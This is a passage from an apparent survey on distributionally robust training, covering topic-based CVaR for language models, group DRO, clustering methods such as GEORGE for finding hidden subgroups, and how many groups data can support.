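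The oracle did only slightly better, so better topics would not have recovered much more of the loss. The remaining gap is more likely due to the lower limit of 0.2 on α, which capped the weight on reviews at 50%, so the model still had to learn the news.

Oren and colleagues also tested the models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which are not a subpopulation of the training data. Both kinds of review discuss service, but hotel reviews often mention rooms and locations, while restaurant reviews mention food. Models trained on average loss again did much worse as α* fell from 0.7 to 0.1, and topic CVaR lowered perplexity by about 4 points. Topics chosen for one shift can therefore help with a similar shift.

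In the main runs, α was equal to α* except where α* fell below the lower limit of 0.2. A modeller who does not know the test distribution cannot choose α this way. A wrong value raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. Using α = 0.2 throughout was still better than average-loss training when reviews were rare, but about 2 points worse when the training data was all reviews. At α* = 0.1, the gain over average-loss training shrank roughly linearly as α increased. It must reach zero at α = 1, where the two methods are the same.

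### Removing the topics or the baseline

Oren and colleagues also tested removing the topics and the baseline, one at a time. Without topics, at α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 at every α*, including α* = 1, where the training data contained no news and average-loss training reached 32. Protecting arbitrary subsets therefore made the model much worse even when the training and test data came from the same source.

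Oren and colleagues explain that the worst subset can consist entirely of disfluent sentences unlike any real test data. This is plausible, but sentence length may also have contributed. Long sentences have higher log losses, so the hardest fifth will contain many of them, garbled or not. The result is strong evidence against choosing sentences by their raw loss, but it does not show how much of the harm came from bad text.

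Removing the baseline did less damage. The model still worked, but its advantage shrank as the share of news grew, because training on raw losses puts more weight on news, which has higher entropy.

The improvement was also uneven within the reviews. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to typical remarks about food and service, such as "huge servings, so plenty for leftovers". Average-loss training did better on reviews that mentioned accidents or locations, which are closer to news. The perplexity for all reviews combines large gains on typical sentences with losses on some others.

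### What the Yelp experiment isolates

The training methods used the same architecture, data and optimiser settings, and Oren and colleagues had tuned those settings for average-loss training on reviews. The lower perplexity must therefore come from the training objective, and the two ablations show that both of its components matter.

The test of the choice of groups was much easier. Restaurant reviews and newswire differ in vocabulary and style, so almost any reasonable clustering would separate them, and the test distribution was close to one or a few topics. This makes the small gap between LDA and the oracle less impressive. All the reported perplexities are for reviews of some kind, so a method designed to protect every large enough mixture of ten topics was tested on essentially one target.

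*No News is Good News* (Ngo, 2021) criticises the news corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark, because its text dates from 2011 and news changes so quickly that models' measured performance on it falls over time. This matters little here, since the news served to dilute the reviews and the main test did not use it. A more important limitation is that the corpus consists of single sentences.

A rough calculation shows why. In the idealised example from the previous section, the loss on a review sentence was 2.3 nats above its minimum with average-loss training and 0.7 with equal weights. Spread over a 15-word sentence, the difference of 1.6 nats is about 0.11 per word, enough to lower perplexity from 43 to 38.6, which is most of the observed gain. Spread over a 300-word review, the same difference would lower perplexity only to 42.8, because after the first few words the model's predictions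 already reflect that the text is a review.

Real models can also learn a topic better when it gets more weight, so the gain on long documents could be larger than this. But much of the 2019 result may reflect a model that assigned more probability to reviews at the start of each sentence. If so, fixed weights might have done nearly as well. Oren and colleagues compared topic CVaR only with average-loss training, an early-stopped version of it, and their own ablations. They did not try sampling all ten topics equally often. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on photographs, sampling groups equally often came within a few points of group DRO.

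### Groups in classification

Hu and colleagues had compared average-loss training, example-level robustness and grouped training a year earlier, on eight classification datasets with between 748 and 70,000 examples. They trained linear models and averaged each result over 50 random splits into training and test data. They used the class labels as groups in all eight datasets. In four of them, they also merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes as subcategories.

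The closest of these to a test of topics is 20 Newsgroups, with 18,040 posts from twenty online discussion groups. The merged version had seven broad classes. The model had to predict only the broad class, but grouped training also used the newsgroup each training post came from. The table gives the error on new data, first with the groups in their usual proportions and then under the worst mixture of groups within a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5, in per cent:

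| Dataset with subcategories | Average loss | Example-level robustness | Grouped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 19.0 / 35.6 | 20.6 / 37.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 / 62.1 | 44.2 / 66.2 | 40.7 / 50.5 |
| Letters | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 13.3 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 23.2 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Grouped training had the lowest error under the worst mixture on all four datasets. With class labels as groups, it also had the lowest worst-mixture error on seven of the eight datasets, and it practically tied with average-loss training on the satellite images. Its effect on ordinary error varied a lot. Ordinary error nearly doubled on the letters but did not rise on a phishing dataset, where grouped training lowered worst-mixture error from 7.6% to 6.5%.

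Example-level robustness had a higher ordinary error than average-loss training in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly, and a higher error under the worst mixture of groups in nine. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error over all subsets, which the method is meant to reduce, was therefore no lower either. It did achieve the lowest worst-case value of the smooth training loss. Hu and colleagues suspect that it was too sensitive to outliers.

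Hu and colleagues evaluated grouped training on the same groups, and with the same divergence and radius, that they had used to train it. The good results therefore show that the method optimises its intended objective and that the benefit carries over to new examples. They provide no evidence that newsgroups, or class labels, are the groups whose proportions would change in practice.

The shift in topic proportions has to be fairly large before grouped training is worthwhile. On 20 Newsgroups, it raised ordinary error by 4.3 points and lowered error under the worst mixture of topics by 4.5 points. If the test proportions move in a straight line from the usual ones towards those that are worst for the average-loss model, these figures guarantee that the grouped model has lower error only from about the halfway point.

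### Later tests on other tasks

Later comparisons tested topic-based groups on shifts that had less to do with subject matter. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) first had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative. They gave it a misleading cue by adding the word "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones. They then tested it on the four combinations of label and cue. They also used two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, in which the model had to recognise abusive language and the groups were combinations of label and English dialect.

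Their version of topic CVaR combined ten LDA topics with the group DRO update of Sagawa and colleagues, so the experiment tests the usefulness of topics more than the original algorithm. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when no group labels were available for choosing settings (except in the last row, which used the true groups):

| Training method | Film reviews | Smaller tweet collection | Larger tweet collection |
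|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| LDA topics | 5.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| Example-level robustness | 28.1 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| True groups | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

Grouping by topic barely helped on the film reviews and hurt performance on the smaller tweet collection. On the larger one, the first three methods are too close to distinguish, given standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. When Michel and colleagues allowed group labels in the validation data, topic-based and average-loss training scored within about a point of each other on both tweet collections.

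The last row shows that training on groups works well on these tasks if the groups are right, so the topics were the problem. A topic model sorts film reviews by words such as genre names, but the misleading cue appears across subjects. Michel and colleagues even gave the topic model an advantage by keeping very common words such as "so", which topic models usually discard. Example-level robustness did better on the film reviews because the reviews that contradicted the cue had high losses, and it can find them from their losses alone. In the Yelp ablation, by contrast, high-loss sentences were the wrong ones to emphasise.

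Good group labels are not always enough either. Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, studied requests to voice assistants. They clustered the requests by wording or by what people asked for, then moved some clusters into the test set, either entirely or leaving a remnant that made up 2% to 3% of the training data. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, and gave topic CVaR and group DRO the true clusters as groups.

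Both methods did poorly, despite being tuned as much as the others. Training on the examples with the highest losses in each batch, a form of example-level robustness, often beat average-loss training and was never significantly worse in 16 scenarios. Broscheit and colleagues suspect that the clusters were the problem, because some had as few as ten examples and many contained nearly identically worded requests, which made overfitting easy. The topic guarantee also did not apply to clusters that were missing from the training data.

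The most recent comparison gave mixed results. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned four BERT-type models on sentences about demographic groups and measured how often they preferred stereotypes. On one benchmark, where 50% means no preference, their topic CVaR scored closer to 50% than average-loss training in 11 of 12 comparisons. With DistilBERT, for instance, it lowered the score from 65.7% to 54.8% on the largest training set. On another benchmark, it often did worse than average-loss training, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to LDA topics unrelated to bias.

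The formula Gandhi and colleagues give keeps the hardest examples within every topic, whereas the original method selects whole topics. They also fine-tuned each model only once, so their figures do not show how much chance contributed.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Yelp and news experiment with larger models or more varied text. *COCO-DR* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method to train a search model, clustering the search queries and giving harder clusters more weight. The model did very well on average across 18 search tasks for which it had no labelled examples. But it had already trained on the documents from those tasks, and its weights also favour clusters whose updates help other clusters, so its success is weak evidence of how well pure worst-case training works. Yu and colleagues call the benefits of DRO "more ambivalent" than those of further pretraining, and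 see them mostly where explicit groups exist.

Researchers have used group DRO at a far larger scale for a different purpose, choosing data proportions for language models. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) includes such a method as a baseline, on about 800 billion tokens in 21 clusters. The method applies worst-case training to a small proxy model, then trains a larger model on data resampled with the resulting weights.

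## Finding groups by clustering, and how many to use

Group DRO worked well on Michel and colleagues' film reviews with the true groups and hardly at all with topics, but most applications have no list of true groups. The modeller can take groups from records that came with the data, ask people to label examples, or use a program to group examples by similarity.

### Where groups come from

Existing records, or metadata, are the easiest source of groups to obtain. A web page has a publisher and a date, and a medical scan has a hospital. These groups are easy to explain, and they often grow or shrink as a whole, such as when a new hospital starts using a model. But a single newspaper covers dozens of subjects, and the recorded categories may be unrelated to the model's mistakes. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapts image models using existing metadata. In one training setting, group DRO scored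 52.5% with cell lines as the groups and 42.3% with the laboratory plates that held the samples. The paper concludes that groups must be relevant to the task and that very fine groups fragment the training. Cell lines are both more relevant and less fine than plates, so this comparison cannot show which difference explains the higher score.

Human labels can isolate a known problem exactly, such as waterbirds photographed on land, but they are expensive, and the people writing the labelling instructions have to know about the problem in advance. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) therefore proposes testing methods under "partial subgroup knowledge", where the data used to choose a model lacks some of the groups that matter once the model is in use.

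Topic models and clustering need no labels and can find groups that nobody thought of. But they group examples by whatever similarity is most prominent, which may be unrelated to where the model fails.

### How a topic model assigns a sentence

Oren and colleagues formed their ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, describe every document as the product of an imaginary random process:

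1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of k proportions that add up to 1.
2. For each word position, draw one of the k topics according to θ.
3. Draw a word from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary.

Fitting the model reverses this process. Given only the words, the program searches for topics and proportions that would make those words likely. Words that tend to occur in the same documents therefore get high probability in the same topic. The model ignores word order, and the modeller chooses the number of topics, k. Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" for the topics beyond their usefulness as distributions over words.

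Oren and colleagues treated each sentence as a document and set the Dirichlet parameter for topic proportions to 0.1, a low value that favours few topics per sentence. Once LDA has fitted the topics, the probability that a word w came from topic k is proportional to θ_k, the proportion of topic k in the sentence, times the probability of w under that topic. They summed these probabilities over the words in each sentence and assigned the sentence to the topic with the highest total.

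Take an invented sentence with three informative words, two topics, and equal topic proportions:

| Word | Probability of the word under finance | Probability of the word under food | Share for finance | Share for food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| charged | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| soup | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Total | | | 1.51 | 1.49 |

The sentence is assigned to finance, and training then treats it as entirely financial. Blei and colleagues designed LDA to let a document mix topics, because they found the assumption of one topic per document often too limiting for large collections. Topic CVaR needs one topic per sentence because it weights each sentence by its topic. That assumption is more plausible for a sentence than for a whole document, but a sentence gives LDA only a few words from which to infer a topic.

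### Hidden stratification

LDA does not use the model that will be trained, so it has no information about where that model fails. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) instead looks for groups inside a trained classifier. The paper addresses hidden stratification, meaning large differences in performance between subclasses that the labels do not distinguish. It cites a chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

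Some subclasses are inherently hard to classify because they resemble another class so closely that no available model can tell them apart. Others do badly only because they are rare, and group DRO can help with those.

A simplified version of their example for rarity has two features. Most examples of class + lie near the point (4, 4), and a small fraction lie near (−4, 2). Class − is the mirror image, with most examples near (−4, −4) and a few near (4, −2). As the rare subclasses shrink, average-loss training approaches the rule "predict + if x₁ + x₂ is positive". The rare + examples then score −4 + 2 = −2, so the model gets nearly all of them wrong. Group DRO finds the rule "predict + if 4x₂ − x₁ is positive", which gives both kinds of + example a score of 12 and both kinds of − example a score of −12. One straight line can therefore classify all four subclasses correctly, but average-loss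 training moves toward a different line because it is further from the common subclasses.

### GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues call their method GEORGE. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary class labels with average loss.
2. Record each example's features, which are the activations in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Reduce the features to one or two dimensions, and cluster the examples of each class separately.
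4. Train a new classifier by group DRO with the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on validation data.

Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are the ones most likely to contain a rare, failing subclass. GEORGE therefore tries 2 to 10 clusters per class and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then tries splitting each cluster into five, and keeps a new part only if it is large enough and improves the score. It skips this splitting when the features have one dimension. No step uses subclass labels. The whole procedure takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

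A failing subclass should be visible in the features, because the classifier's prediction depends on an image only through them. If two subclasses of the same class had identical feature distributions, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies a difference in feature distributions, and a larger accuracy gap requires a larger difference.

Suppose a class has two equally common subclasses, and a classifier is right on 90% of one and 60% of the other. If we split the class into correct and incorrect predictions, 60% of the correct group comes from the easier subclass and 80% of the incorrect group comes from the harder one. But if the harder subclass makes up only 5% of the class, it supplies only 17% of the incorrect group. That is more than triple its share of the class, but most of the group still comes from the easier subclass.

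The argument also requires a classifier that still makes mistakes on its training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues used a strongly regularised first network and clustered by a single number, each example's position relative to the decision boundary. They acknowledge that this essentially picks out the examples the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE then comes close to grouping by loss, and on noisy text this would bring back the problem with garbled sentences.

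The argument is weaker still for language models. In classification, all examples within a class have the same correct answer, so their loss is a function of the features. In next-word prediction, the loss also depends on which word comes next, so two groups of text with identical features can have different losses, and no clustering of the features would separate them.

### The theorem and its Gaussian assumption

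Sohoni and colleagues also prove that estimated subclasses can be as good as true ones. Their theorem assigns examples to subclasses by probability. To estimate the loss on subclass c, it weights each example x in the class by

w(x, c) = p(x | c) / p(x | class).

If a subclass makes up 10% of its class and an example has an 80% chance of belonging to it, the example gets a weight of 8. If the probabilities are correct, the weighted average loss over the class equals the subclass's average loss in expectation.

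The probabilities have to be estimated from the data, using the Gaussian assumption. If each subclass has its own Gaussian distribution in feature space, and the loss and the model do not change too abruptly, an existing algorithm can recover the mixture of Gaussians from n examples with an error of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting model's worst-subclass loss exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most the same order, which is also the rate for training with the true labels.

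The proof bounds the error in a subclass's loss by 3Mε/π plus a term of order 1/√n, where M is the largest possible loss, ε is the error in the estimated distributions, and π is the smallest estimated subclass share. With M = 1 and π = 0.01, ε has to be 0.0001 to keep the first term at 0.03. The theorem also assumes that the modeller knows the number of subclasses and has the feature space in which they are Gaussian. In the experiments, Sohoni and colleagues assigned each example to a single cluster because this worked better than using probabilities. The theorem supports the idea that the approach can work in principle, but it is little help in predicting how well it will do on a particular dataset.

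### Results and cluster quality

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on Waterbirds, CelebA, a digit task with 95% of the 8s removed, and ISIC, which involves classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. The table shows performance on the worst subclass, measured for ISIC by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. For Waterbirds with true subclasses, the table uses the figure quoted in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026).

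| Dataset | Average loss | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Digits with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC, benign lesions without a coloured patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE closed nearly half of the gap on Waterbirds, about a quarter on CelebA, and had no effect on ISIC. The quality of the clusters explains much of this. For each subclass, Sohoni and colleagues found the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of that cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls into the cluster:

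| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men in CelebA | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, with pretrained features | 6% | 93% | 68% |
| The digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| ISIC, no patch | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| ISIC, biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

(The figures are minimums. All runs reached them except for the digit 8 and the biopsy subclass, where 80% and 70% did.)

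On CelebA, 86% of the cluster meant to represent blond men consisted of other blond faces, so group DRO gave them most of the extra weight. Default GEORGE did worse on this dataset than two simpler versions of group DRO, one using the two classes as groups and the other using random groups within each class. The rise from 40.3% to 53.7% is therefore poor evidence that clustering helped, since stronger regularisation and more weight on the smaller class could account for it.

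Clustering BiT embeddings, features from a network pretrained on a very large image collection, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.3%. Precision rose to 93%, and the clusters separated men from women among the faces that were not blond. Recall fell, which suggests that it matters more for a group to be mostly pure than complete. But BiT did worse than the default features on the other three datasets, and it never put the 8s in a separate cluster. Even on CelebA its silhouette score was lower, so it would have failed GEORGE's own selection rule. The CelebA result shows that good clusters can raise worst-group accuracy, but finding out which features produce them took subclass labels.

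On ISIC, by contrast, the clusters were good but performance still didn't improve. True subclass labels didn't help either, and group DRO barely reduced even the training loss on lesions without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify.

The clusters were still useful for diagnosing a model's weaknesses. In 70% of the runs on ISIC, GEORGE found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, a distinction that the experimenters had not labelled. On Waterbirds, the clusters revealed that the average-loss model did worse on some groups, but understated how much worse. Its accuracy was 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group.

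### Later methods for discovering groups

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) still uses the basic recipe, fitting a mixture of two Gaussians within each of two classes to get four groups. This matches the true number of groups in its simulation, but with real data the true number is not known.

Other methods use the classifier's mistakes directly. Garg and colleagues build a tree, sending examples that the model classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one, and then repeating the split. They also give a formula for when this finds the minority. Suppose that a misleading cue agrees with the correct label on a fraction ρ of the data, and that the model follows the cue except on a fraction ε of examples in every group. The minority, where cue and label disagree, then makes up this share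 of the mistakes:

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, although the minority is 5% of the data. At ε = 0.1 it would be 32%. The method therefore works best when the first model relies almost completely on the cue. In the experiments, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of benign lesions without a patch. Wrong labels also produce mistakes, so on noisy data the hard branch would collect mislabelled examples too.

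*ProME* splits the training data in half instead. It measures how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and divides the examples at the median. Even if every minority example falls into the lower half, the split at most doubles the minority's share. ProME's bound on the loss of the true groups includes a term ρ (unrelated to the ρ above) for the distance between each true group and the nearest inferred one. Its experiments do not estimate this distance. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land could make up at most 2.3% of either half, so the distance is about 0.98 out of a possible 1 and the bound is almost uninformative.

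ProME reports worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments after refitting the network's last layer on validation data with group labels. In one controlled comparison, inferring the groups from the network being trained instead of a frozen one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. But after the last layer was refitted on a modest set of reliable group labels, the two versions reached 90.3% and 90.6%, so the way the groups were inferred made almost no difference.

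### How many groups the data can support

More groups give the adversary a finer choice, but each group's loss then rests on fewer examples. Consider a fixed model, N independent examples, m equal groups, and losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured loss of a group with N/m examples is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2(N/m)t²). The probability that this happens in at least one of the m groups is at most m times as large (the union bound). Setting the product to 5% and solving for t gives

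t = √( m ln(40m) / (2N) ).

With 95% confidence, every group's measured loss is then within t of its true loss.

Very coarse groups have the opposite problem, because a failing part can disappear in the average. Suppose that among a million examples there is a set of 1,000 on which the model is wrong 60% of the time, and that it is wrong 10% of the time on everything else. The last column assumes the best case, in which the group boundaries never mix the failing examples with others unless the group is larger than 1,000:

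| Groups | Examples per group | Possible error t | Error rate of a group with failing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

We can be sure that the failing group is worse than the others only if its error rate exceeds 0.10 by more than 2t. This happens with 100 and 1,000 groups. With 10 groups, the failing examples raise the group's error rate too little to detect. With 10,000 groups, the difference falls just short of 2t, and with 100,000 the measurements are useless.

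Boundaries in the wrong place can undo the benefit of finer groups. If the 1,000 failing examples were spread evenly over ten of the 1,000 groups, each of those ten would have an error rate of only 0.15, and a t of 0.07 would hide it.

Measurement error affects training as well as evaluation, because group DRO focuses on the group with the highest measured loss. If a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, about 160 of 100,000 groups of ten examples would still have five or more mistakes by chance, and training would concentrate on them. Very small groups therefore bring back the problems of example-level robustness.

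The formula is only a rough guide. Hoeffding's inequality allows for even the most variable losses, and for error rates near 10%, a normal approximation would reduce the 0.07 to about 0.04. But a model fits its own training examples better than new ones, especially in small groups, so the table overstates how reliable training losses are. For language models, the calculation also needs a cap on the loss, because log loss has no upper limit. Real groups also differ in size, and losses are hardest to measure in the smallest ones. For a single group of 56 examples, t is already 0.18.

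The formula also gives the maximum number of groups for an acceptable error. A million examples can support about 500 equal groups if an error of 0.05 is acceptable. This limit hardly matters at the scale of language-model pretraining, where 800 billion tokens split into 21 clusters average about 38 billion tokens per cluster.

Experiments show the same rise and fall. On the digit task, Sohoni and colleagues fixed the number of clusters per class and measured worst-subclass accuracy:

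| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-subclass accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

Using 100 clusters per class did worse than average-loss training, which uses no clusters and reached 93.9%. Between 2 and 10 clusters, the exact number made little difference. Fodeh and colleagues also compared five increasingly fine groupings of their patient messages. The main categories worked best, and neighbouring levels gave stable results.

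### When the groups are wrong

A difference in performance between two groups does not show that they are the right groups to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a chest X-ray model that did better on one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as cues for disease. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well on both sexes.

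Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in three image datasets and one of online comments. In their X-ray version, the cue is a pacemaker, whose presence matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex, 80% for the other, and half of the test images. They trained 306 models with four methods and up to 15 groupings, and some groupings did worse than no correction. They attribute the differences to how closely reweighting the groups can match the test distribution.

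Grouping by sex fails because pacemaker and diagnosis agree in 80% to 95% of images in any mixture of the two sexes, so no weights can bring the rate down to 50%. Grouping by the combination of pacemaker and diagnosis can bring it down to 50%, because it separates the images where the two agree from those where they disagree. The best way to help one sex may therefore be to train on groups that are not based on sex.

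Group labels can be wrong even when the groups are well chosen. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied methods that refit a network's last layer on data balanced by group. They found, in theory and in experiments, that errors in the group labels lower worst-group accuracy. On several public datasets, their alternative, which doesn't use group labels, did better than the leading methods that do once 5% of those labels were wrong.

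A 5% error rate in the background labels greatly lowers their precision for rare groups. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, then at that error rate half of the waterbirds labelled "land" are really on water. If only 1% are on land, the label's precision falls to 16%, about the same as that of GEORGE's cluster for blond men.

Errors in the class labels are a separate problem. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE, after discarding small clusters, still worked if each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had examples. Beyond that point, a cluster of errors is hard to tell from a real subclass. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) avoids this by using a small, carefully labelled dataset to estimate how much each other training example helps the worst group. Mislabelled examples from the minority got weights close to zero,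 and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels in the remaining data were corrupted.

The mix of examples within a correctly labeled group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species within Waterbirds' minority group, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The labels were still accurate, but the group "waterbirds on land" was too broad to capture the change.

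### Criteria for choosing groups

The theory and the experiments suggest that a good group has four properties. It should be likely to become more or less common as a unit, because the guarantee covers only changes in group proportions. Its examples should be similar in the ways that affect the model's performance, so that its average loss does not hide a subset on which the model does badly. It should be large enough to measure. People should also be able to recognise it, so they can judge whether it might grow and whether any high loss comes from real examples or from errors.

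Splitting groups makes the examples in each more similar but leaves fewer of them, as the calculation for a million examples shows. One can decide how much measurement error is tolerable, work out the smallest group size that achieves it, and split groups only down to that size. Garg and colleagues similarly merge any hard branch below a minimum size back into its easy neighbour. A minimum size limits measurement error, but it can absorb a rare subclass into a larger group. In that case, collecting more examples of the subclass is better than any choice of boundary.

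Recognisability can also conflict with similarity. Clustering by a model's mistakes is the most direct way to isolate a failure, but nobody can say when "examples that the first network nearly got wrong" would become more common. Groups defined by publisher or hospital are easy to recognise and could plausibly become more or less common as a whole, but they mix easy and hard examples. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* has an unusually good case for its groups, because the medical tests that define them also determine what information the model receives about each patient.

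For text, a sensible starting point is a moderate number of topics or sources that people have inspected. A cluster should be split off only if it has a high loss on new data and someone can say what its examples have in common. Oren and colleagues' ten topics roughly fit this description, although they published no comparison with other numbers. When people can't settle on one list of groups, some methods let groups overlap and others learn the adversary's weights.

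Models can be evaluated on different groups from those used in training. This is a useful check because a method that does well only on its training groups may have learned little beyond the boundaries between them. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) evaluated its models under several subgroup definitions, combining different personal attributes and splitting continuous ones at the median or at quartiles. Its method generally kept its strong worst-group performance across these definitions.

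## Ways to limit the worst case without fixing the groups in advance

A fixed list of groups protects only the groups its author thought of. In some applications nobody can draw up the right list. Duchi and colleagues point out, for example, that US lenders are not allowed to ask loan applicants about their race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. In other applications the list is wrong. Topic groups, for instance, barely helped a film-review classifier stop relying on the word "so". Example-level robustness needs no list, but its adversary can select errors and noise from anywhere in the data. Several methods restrict the adversary without using a list, and under some conditions even an unrestricted adversary finds a hidden group.

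### Unknown groups that shrink

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) consider an online service whose users belong to several groups. The operator does not know how many groups there are or who belongs to each. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so their group supplies less data for the next version of the model, which then serves the group's remaining users even worse.

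In their simplest example, a model chooses one number, and its loss for each user is the squared distance to that user's value, which is −1 in one group and 1 in the other. If the groups are equally large, average-loss training chooses 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. A fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays for the next round, and equal numbers of new users join both groups. Suppose each group has settled at 1,000 users, and chance then changes the sizes to 1,010 and 990. The chosen number moves by 0.01 towards the larger group. Slightly more of that group now stays and slightly more of the other leaves, so the gap between them grows from 20 users to 22. The gap keeps growing until the model serves the larger group almost exclusively.

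Hashimoto and colleagues counter this by minimising the worst case over a chi-square ball large enough to contain every group with at least a share α of the users. They measure the divergence as the average of (r − 1)², where r is again the adversary's multiplier, and set the radius to (1/α − 1)². At α = 0.2 the radius is 16, which makes an already cautious method more cautious than its guarantee requires. A radius of 4 would be enough, because a group with a fifth of the data has multipliers between 0 and 5 that average 1, so the average of r² is at most 5 and the divergence is at most 4.

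As in the three-topic example, variation within groups loosens the bound, most of all when a group with a low average loss contains a few examples with very high losses.

In a simulation with two initially equal groups, one linear classifier could classify both well, but the best classifier for either group was right only half the time on the other. In most runs with average-loss training, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%.

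Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. For each of five mixtures of the two dialects, they trained one bigram model with average loss and one with the robust objective. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with one of these ten systems, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers simulated later rounds from these answers. For the African-American tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell only slightly for the Standard American tweets.

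Example-level robustness did much worse on Yelp reviews, where it more than doubled perplexity. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. The workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, a preference perplexity does not capture. The workers were also copying tweets assigned to them, so the experiment measured how well the systems handled text in a dialect, not how satisfied its speakers would be.

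Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the subset it protects may differ from the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also left open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown groups and ignore outliers. Researchers later attempted this with trimming.

### When the hardest examples do point to a group

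Duchi and Namkoong describe cases in which CVaR training approaches the best model for the worst hidden group as α falls. In one, the data come from several populations with different means but identical, normally distributed noise, and the task is to estimate a single centre under squared loss. Average-loss training returns the overall mean. As α approaches zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the point that minimises the largest distance to any population mean.

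Suppose 90% of the data lie around 0 and 10% around 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The average-loss estimate is 1, nine units from the minority's mean. As α approaches 0, the CVaR estimate approaches 5, the same value that group DRO would give with the groups specified. At α = 0.1 it is already about 4.2. This works because the noise is the same everywhere, so the hardest examples come from the populations furthest from the estimate.

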